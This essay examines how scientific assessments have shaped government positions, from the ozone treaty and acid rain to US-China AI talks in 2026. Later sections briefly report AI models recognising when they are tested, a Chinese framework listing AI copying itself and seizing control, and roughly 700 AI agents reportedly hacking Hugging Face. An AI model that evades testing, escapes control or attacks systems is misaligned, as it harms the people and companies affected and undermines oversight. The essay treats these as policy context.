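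The best evidence of sceptics changing their minds comes from inside the American government. Early in 1987 a group of officials around Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reopened the scientific argument and opposed cutting CFCs by more than 20%. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers was also sceptical at first, but in May it found that a freeze with a 20% cut would bring benefits about 100 times its cost, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A further 30% cut also looked worthwhile. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported.

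National Security Archive researchers think the economists' analysis must have played a major role, though they call what happened in those six days something of a mystery. Benedick credited Secretary of State George Shultz. Either way, the economists could support a treaty without being sure of the science. If their figures assumed that the theory was correct, the first cuts would have been worth their cost even to a government that thought the theory had little more than a 1% chance of being right. A sceptical state facing an AI pause has a harder choice, because it may be giving up something worth far more than cheap refrigerants.

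In draft testimony kept in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a folder of White House papers, EPA officials estimated that a 30% cut would cost only about $700 million up to the year 2000. They thought companies could achieve much of the cut through recycling and existing materials. But DuPont expected to sell one promising new substitute for $2 to $4 a pound, compared with about 70 cents for the CFC it would replace. An expert panel convened by the EPA concluded that only worldwide regulation would create a market for such chemicals. So cheaper substitutes can't explain the 1987 treaty, although the prospect of substitutes probably made it easier to sign.

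### How the treaty's reviews tightened it

In September 1987, 24 nations and the EC signed the Montreal Protocol, as *Global environmental politics* recounts. They promised to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 20% below those levels from 1993 and 50% below from 1998. The last step would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided to stop it. This default favoured the more worried countries, but the sceptics got a decade's delay and a chance to vote against the final cut.

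The treaty also required the parties to reassess its limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with expert panels reporting beforehand. If the parties couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of their total consumption of the chemicals already covered could tighten the limits on those chemicals, and the decision bound all parties. A government that signed in 1987 therefore accepted a procedure whose results it couldn't fully control.

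The decisive evidence came soon afterwards, in March 1988, when an international panel reported that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica, and that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Benedick notes that the models behind the treaty had predicted neither finding. Scientists had also missed the Antarctic collapse in satellite data because programmers had set their computers to reject readings far below what the models allowed.

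That same month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, three weeks after refusing to do so, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. By June 1990 the EC wanted to eliminate CFCs, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The parties agreed that month to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrialised countries. A chronology by the US agency NOAA lists new assessments in 1989 and 1991, each a year before the parties strengthened the treaty.

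The timing is consistent with the science having influenced positions, because estimates changed first and positions followed within two years. But substitutes were also becoming available, and companies that could make them stood to gain from a ban. Falkner (2005) argues that global corporations helped solve the problem as well as cause it. Developing countries had the same evidence and still opposed the faster timetable in 1989, citing the cost of substitutes and scientific uncertainty. China and India joined only after the 1990 meeting had created a fund to help poorer countries pay, so the evidence was not enough for them without financial help.

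### Acid rain and the RAINS model

Sulphur from power stations can travel hundreds of miles before it falls as acid rain. In the 1970s Sweden and Norway blamed foreign emissions for killing fish in their lakes, while Britain and West Germany resisted calls for cuts. International monitoring soon showed that the pollution crossed borders, but the treaty that European and North American governments signed in 1979 contained no binding limits.

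West Germany began to support international limits on sulphur emissions in 1982, after its own scientists had reported widespread damage to German forests. This is one of the clearest cases of a finding changing a government's view, though earlier evidence of damage to lakes abroad hadn't had the same effect. The German Green movement was also growing quickly at the time, and the government expected to impose costs on its own power stations, which gave it a reason to want the same rules for its neighbours. Later research found the forest damage less severe than Germans had feared.

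In 1985, 21 countries signed the Helsinki Protocol, which required each to cut its sulphur emissions by 30% by 1993. Britain and Poland refused to sign. The members complied, but critics thought the uniform cut was poorly matched to where sulphur was doing harm.

Researchers at IIASA, an institute near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, built a computer model called RAINS. It traced each country's emissions to the places where they fell, compared the amount with what the soil and water there could absorb, and estimated what different cuts would cost. Negotiators could use it to look for the cheapest way to achieve a given level of protection. They used RAINS in preparing the 1994 Oslo Protocol, which set different targets for different countries. Governments supplied much of the data on their own ecosystems, which gave them less reason to reject the results.

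Governments still bargained over the numbers. Britain accepted an 80% cut from 1980 levels but got until 2010 to make it, and its power companies were already switching from coal to gas for commercial reasons. In eastern Europe, emissions fell as heavy industry collapsed after 1989. In research summarised by Clark and colleagues, Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in central and eastern Europe largely because politics there had changed, and much less because the assessments had. RAINS seems to have helped governments divide up the emission cuts once they wanted a deal, but there is less evidence that it persuaded any of them to want one.

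### Climate reports that governments approved

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, grew partly out of the ozone talks. In 1987, Benedick recommended a formal international body for climate science because he expected a larger and more diverse group to be more credible. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental measures also liked the idea, because they thought it would give governments more control over the science.

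Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, so their governments can't easily claim later that they never accepted it. Governments that approve the same summary can still adopt different policies. American delegates approved the summaries of the third assessment in early 2001, but in March President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which would have required the United States to cut its emissions. That June, after a committee of the National Academies had broadly endorsed the IPCC's conclusions, Bush announced a research programme to "study areas of uncertainty". European governments, which had approved the same summaries, later ratified Kyoto.

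Part of the explanation is that the agreed text covers only some of what a government needs to know. *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022) cites a survey in which economists' estimates of the harm from one extra ton of carbon dioxide ranged from about $13 to $2,387. Two governments can agree on the physics and still differ by a factor of about 180 on how much it is worth paying to prevent the damage.

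Much the same science sometimes had a greater effect later. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and a 1983 review confirmed the estimate. Neither report had as much impact as a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, which prompted a series of hearings in Congress. Wendy Torrance, whose study Clark and colleagues also summarise, attributes the difference largely to the political setting. Even after the conference, the Reagan and first Bush administrations kept climate policy in the president's office, which limited the effect of a 1987 law meant to develop that policy.

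### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Carl Sagan and four other American scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and chill the planet for months. Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions from similar calculations. Both superpowers thus learned of a danger that would strike the attacker as well as the victim, which makes this the closest of these cases to the risk of human extinction from AI.

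Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a February 1985 interview, comparing it to the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader a month later, said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. But he was speaking long after the event, and a statesman has good reason to remember being moved by science.

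The dates give little reason to think that nuclear winter research had a large effect on disarmament. Reagan had already said in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nobody should ever fight one. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was possible and cited it to support existing policies, including missile defence. By 1986 better climate models were predicting much milder cooling. Reagan and Gorbachev signed their first big disarmament treaty in December 1987, when the scientific case for nuclear winter was weaker than it had been four years earlier. The treaty eliminated a class of land-based missiles but left tens of thousands of warheads, far more than Sagan and his colleagues thought could cause a nuclear winter. Gorbachev's need to cut military spending and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 are at least equally plausible causes.

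| Case | Disagreement beforehand | Change in estimates | Change in positions | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, to 1987 | How much ozone CFCs would destroy | Modellers' forecasts converged | The EC went from a production limit to a 50% cut | Low cost of cuts, American pressure |
| Ozone, after 1987 | Whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss | Strong agreement that they had | The EC and the United States backed a phase-out | New substitutes, payments to poorer countries |
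| Acid rain | Whether exported sulphur did serious harm | Large in West Germany after damage at home | West Germany switched in 1982, Britain later | Green politics, cheap gas, industrial collapse |
| Climate | How far people were warming the planet, and at what cost | Official agreement on the main physical findings | Governments kept different policies | Cost of cuts, later cheaper renewable energy |
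| Nuclear winter | Whether smoke would chill the planet | Leaders voiced concern, then scientists lowered their estimates | No clear change | Soviet economic strain, Chernobyl |

### Why some assessments have more influence

The political scientist Peter Haas explains such cases through expert communities, networks of specialists who share beliefs about what causes a problem and want governments to solve it. Officials turn to these experts on technical questions they can't judge for themselves, and the same experts may advise several governments at once. Ozone fits this fairly well, since atmospheric scientists had close ties to UNEP and to American agencies. But the theory doesn't explain why the White House economists came to agree, or why experts had so much less success with climate change.

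Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, who edited a 2006 book of case studies, put more weight on how governments see the assessment process. Users must find an assessment salient (relevant to their decisions), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (fair to their interests). Clark and colleagues think all three are necessary for influence but not sufficient. Japan's complaint about Würzburg concerned legitimacy, since a country left out of the meeting had no particular reason to trust its result. Frank Biermann found that global climate and biodiversity assessments had far less influence in India than in developed countries.

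A difficulty with this theory is that governments can disagree about whether the same report is legitimate, and a government that dislikes a conclusion can always complain about the procedure. Maas, Montana and colleagues (2021), in *Effectively empowering*, object that organisers have reduced the three properties to a checklist. They would rather ask which people, including campaigners and local officials, an assessment helps to act.

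Other critics think interests come first and governments choose the science to match. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, predict a country's position from how badly the problem would hurt it and how much a solution would cost. A vulnerable country with low costs will push for strict rules, while a less vulnerable country with high costs will resist them. This explains much of the ozone and acid rain record without assuming that governments changed their minds. Yet a country often learns how vulnerable it is from scientists, as West Germany did in the early 1980s. An assessment could therefore change a government's position by changing what the government knows about its own interests.

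### When governments know what the scientists want

Governments may also discount an assessment because they think its authors want a particular policy. In Vosooghi and Caparrós's model, the IPCC wants countries to cut emissions to the level that is best for the world, but countries left to themselves would cut less. The countries know this, and they also know that the IPCC can leave out a finding but can't lie, because others would catch it.

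Suppose the harm from emissions lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and there is a 75% chance that the IPCC knows the true figure. It would like to stay silent about any figure below the average of 0.5, since good news would lead countries to relax. But the countries understand that motive, so they treat silence as a hint of good news and lower their estimate. In equilibrium the IPCC reveals everything above a threshold, which is

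1 − 1/θ + √(1 − θ)/θ,

where θ is the chance that it knows the answer. At 75% the threshold is one-third. An IPCC that found a harm of 0.4 would publish it, though this would disappoint countries that had expected 0.5, because silence would bring their estimate down to 0.33. It would keep quiet about a harm of 0.2. As θ rises to 96% the threshold falls to one-sixth, and a sender that everyone knows to be fully informed can hide nothing.

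Judging by Vosooghi and Caparrós's model, a sceptical government can still learn from scientists whose aims it distrusts, by accepting what they publish and asking what they might have left out. This works only if the government can check the findings. Vosooghi and Caparrós also assume that all countries share the same prior beliefs, which may not be true of a worried state and a sceptical one.

Few studies have measured belief directly. *Global environmental assessments* (Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch, 2017) relied on the perceptions of people who had taken part in two assessments. Participants thought the process had helped frame negotiations and taught them things they could take home to their governments, but people who have spent years on a report aren't the best judges of its effect.

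The economist Valentina Bosetti and colleagues ran an experiment at the 2015 Paris climate conference. They asked negotiators and other policymakers how much the world would warm by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' forecasts, and asked again. The policymakers gave the models less weight than their own earlier estimates. European business students, who started with similar estimates, moved further toward the models' forecasts. Policymakers also moved further when they saw each model's forecast as well as the overall range. The experiment measured only beliefs about temperature, not negotiating positions.

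## AI risk assessments and government positions since 2023

Expert assessments of AI risk are much newer than those on ozone or climate, so there is less history to learn from. The influence of AI assessments is just as hard to separate from that of elections, incidents and rivalry.

### Two groups of experts

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with about 100 experts working on it. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel for the first edition. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in, so governments don't approve the text line by line as they do with IPCC summaries.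 This makes the report quicker to produce but also easier for a government to disown.

Both editions cover loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues found broad agreement that existing systems couldn't cause this, but they reported that experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Worried and sceptical ministers can therefore both find support in the report. Bengio and colleagues didn't count how many experts held each view or attach a probability to any of them.

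The 2026 edition still found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but that they were improving in some of them, such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so testers might miss dangerous abilities. Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States, which had supported the first edition, had declined to back the second. The evidence about loss of control had become somewhat more worrying between the two editions, so it is a poor explanation for the American withdrawal.

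The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them to serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel is supposed to summarise the evidence every year without recommending policies, starting with a report for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Its mandate excludes military AI, which leaves out much of what a government would want to know before giving up a race for military advantage.

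In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's role. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bengio has also co-chaired this panel. A sceptical government could reasonably decide that the two bodies' opinions are not fully independent, though the bodies have different members and procedures.

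### From Bletchley to Paris

The United States, China, Britain and the EU all accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Roussel and colleagues count the declaration as a sign that governments increasingly perceive the danger. The declaration predates every edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the report can't have caused it. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the public warnings that followed, are more likely causes. The declaration didn't limit anyone's AI development, so a government with a q of 1% could sign it as easily as one with a q of 20%.

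Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in October 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases, but that people needn't lose sleep over it. He seemed to consider the risk low, yet he hosted the summit and founded the first national AI safety institute. In February 2025, about two weeks after the first full *International AI Safety Report*, a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and emphasised crime and national security. The report gave Britain no reason to worry less about loss of control, which the institute continued to study. The new government's desire for economic growth and good relations with Washington better explains the change.

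The US government's position changed because of the 2024 election. On 20 January 2025, nine days before Bengio and colleagues published the International AI Safety Report, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. At the AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, described a race that the United States had to win. It also called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. So the administration took some dangers seriously, mostly those in which people misuse the technology.

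China and the EU signed the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that it lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected hard questions about national security. The United States objected to heavy regulation. The declaration had little to do with catastrophe, so the list of signatories is almost no evidence of which governments feared one.

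China has been more explicit about loss of control in its technical guidance than in its diplomacy. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its many listed risks include AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. A second version, published in September 2025, added a principle about preventing loss of control. This is good evidence that Chinese officials know the argument that AI could escape human control and are willing to publish it. But the framework is guidance, and it includes no probabilities and no recommendation that companies stop building more capable systems.

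The EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted a public statement by AI researchers and executives that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The code of practice that accompanies the act, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to assess four main risks, including loss of control. A few months later the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, to reduce the burden on business. Those rules are separate from the ones for the most capable models, so the proposed delay doesn't show that European officials had become less worried about extinction.

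### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

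Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors, while China wanted the talks to be technical rather than political. A government could pursue either aim without believing that AI might escape human control.

China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first round of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in New York in September, as part of the two countries' existing trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent announced there that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked the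 AI platform Hugging Face in July. Amodei had published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month.

These events can't explain the decision to hold talks, which the two presidents had already made in May, but they may well explain the proposal for an alert system. The hack fits best of the possible causes, because a government that saw AI agents attack a company would want to know quickly whether a rival had sent them. A higher estimate of extinction risk could have led to the same proposal, but Bessent's description makes sense without one.

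After the presidents met in Washington later that month, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to these accounts, the two countries will discuss risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It had said that both sides would use Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council calls the talks the "AI Dialogue".

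Before the November round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the presidents met again, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the alert system or what would happen after an alert.

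Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main reported result, that humans should be involved in major military decisions made with AI, comes from Bessent's description on American television the next day. The account from China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks together and keep AI under human control. Neither account describes any result from the planned exchange on testing.

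Leaders can agree on something in conversation and leave it out of a press release, so the Chinese omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. But neither account includes a joint text, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a "major" military action or what China accepted. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

There is little sign that the talks changed either leader's view of catastrophe. Before the September summit, Trump said of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules but acknowledged harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

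Trump's party had lost the midterm elections in between. The losses may have affected the talks with China mainly through farm trade, if they affected them at all. An analyst quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) thought an agricultural deal would help Trump at home and be much easier to reach than one on AI. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

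### Officials who reject the warnings

Trump says he opposes AI regulation because it would help China overtake the United States. He told the UN that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and later wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

This position resembles the dominance doctrine, which Amadori and colleagues distinguish from the extinction doctrine mainly by the assumption that AI's operators will be able to keep control of it. Believers in both doctrines expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful soon. An assessment that reports rapid progress and leaves the question of control open may therefore give a government that already thinks it can control AI more reason to race. To change that government's policy, scientists would need evidence about whether AI can be controlled.

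Other officials distrust the people giving the warnings. In Paris, Vance said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed public fear on advocacy campaigns. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily afford the testing and verification that American AI executives proposed to the UN Security Council in September 2026. At the same meeting, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI.

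A company can profit from a warning that is also true, so a profit motive is a reason to check the warning but not enough reason to dismiss it. Some warnings also went against the interests of the people who gave them. Coxon gave up a job, and Sam Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Amodei had asked for cooperation with China on safety, but had also supported keeping advanced chips from it. A Chinese official who thought extinction quite likely could still have objected to that combination. Pakistan's representative made a similar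 complaint at the Security Council, warning that measures taken in the name of safety shouldn't deny other countries the technology. Pakistan belongs to an AI organisation that China founded in July 2026 with 29 member countries.

### What each government thinks the other believes

Two governments that both fear catastrophe may still race if each thinks the other doubts the risk. Evidence that this is happening would be very useful to negotiators, but there is little so far.

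On the morning of 24 September 2026, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology where it was and added, "That is China's position also." Hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. Trump may have misunderstood Xi or found it convenient to claim Chinese support, but he may also have been partly right. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up, so China could oppose limits on development while worrying more than Trump about where AI leads.

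Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how, in the earlier official dialogue, China seemed to treat AI partly as a way of stabilising the wider relationship, as it had treated climate talks. The Americans approached it as a matter of national security and technology governance. This difference could lead an American official to conclude that the Chinese weren't serious about safety, and a Chinese official to conclude that the Americans wanted an advantage, though it isn't enough to support either conclusion.

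To show that two governments misread each other, researchers would need each government's own q and its guess at the other's. The official texts described here contain none of these numbers. There is also no public record of how ministers' estimates changed after they read the *International AI Safety Report*, or of how much national income or military advantage they would give up to reduce the risk by a given amount. Researchers could question AI negotiators before and after showing them an assessment, as Bosetti and colleagues did with climate negotiators, if governments allowed it and the negotiators answered honestly. Until someone does this, claims that official concern is rising depend on speeches and new institutions, which have other causes.

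### Agreement without shared reasons

Governments have still agreed on some things. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, offers a general explanation. Judges and citizens with opposed moral theories can live under the same law because they often accept a particular result for different reasons and leave the deeper question alone. For example, people may all support protecting an endangered species, some because they think nature is sacred and others because they think the species might yield a medicine.

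In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argued that AI policy experts focused on immediate harms and those focused on long-term dangers could support many of the same policies without settling which problem mattered more. Their argument extends to governments that estimate the risk of catastrophe differently.

A worried state may want the alert channel in case an AI system starts to escape control. Even a sceptical state may want it because one country could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, as a speaker from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warned. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same centre, told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to recognise that both are vulnerable.

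| Measure | Who accepted it | A reason that doesn't depend on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | United States and China | Preventing accidental nuclear war |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | United States and China | Avoiding a crisis over a misread cyberattack |
| Exchange on testing models, planned for November 2026 | Both expected to take part | Keeping dangerous tools from criminals and terrorists |

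Sunstein also describes people agreeing on an abstract principle that they would apply differently. "Human control" of AI has become such a principle. For Bessent it meant that a human should be involved before a major military operation, while for Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, it meant something closer to preventing catastrophe. In a speech on 30 November, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

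Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. This is a clear change of emphasis from Britain's position in early 2025, and Burnham gave loss of control as a reason for it in his speech. But Britain also has a new prime minister, so the change could reflect a more worried person taking office rather than anyone changing their mind. Sceptical governments could accept most of the compact's subjects and might later find that they had accepted different things, because a rule about military operations wouldn't stop a company from letting AI design its successor.

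On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That deadline looks optimistic, since the United States had voted against even a UN panel of scientists.

The United States and China had already stayed out of a much weaker agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta didn't sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or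 common limits on risk. Washington and Beijing had agreed to alert each other six weeks earlier, so the alerts probably weren't why they stayed out. Trump's dislike of global rules is a likelier reason for the American absence, and it would apply whatever his q was.

States can support measures like these for different reasons because they give up little by doing so. Suppose an alert channel lowers each state's payoff by 0.01 on the scale used earlier, where winning a race is worth 1, but prevents cyber crises that would lower it by an average of 0.03. Both states gain 0.02 even if neither thinks extinction is possible. Now suppose a pause lowers each state's payoff by 0.5 and provides the same protection. If the pause also prevents catastrophe, the worried state, with a q of 20%, gains 1.33, while the sceptical state, with a q of 2%, loses 0.29. Protection against cyber crises is enough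 reason for the sceptical state to support the channel, but it hardly affects that state's decision about the pause.

Some analysts hope that modest cooperation will lead to more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with narrow technical problems and discussing red lines or limits on releases only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on earlier US–China arrangements, including one for avoiding military accidents at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Starting with narrow subjects is a sensible way to keep diplomats talking, but a worried state that expects superintelligence within a few years may not have time to build trust gradually.

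A channel also has to work during a crisis. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. If the AI channel does work, it could carry a kind of warning the expert assessments haven't provided, in which a government tells its rival about a dangerous failure in one of its own country's models. Because that admission would be embarrassing, the rival would find it harder to dismiss the warning as a company's sales pitch.
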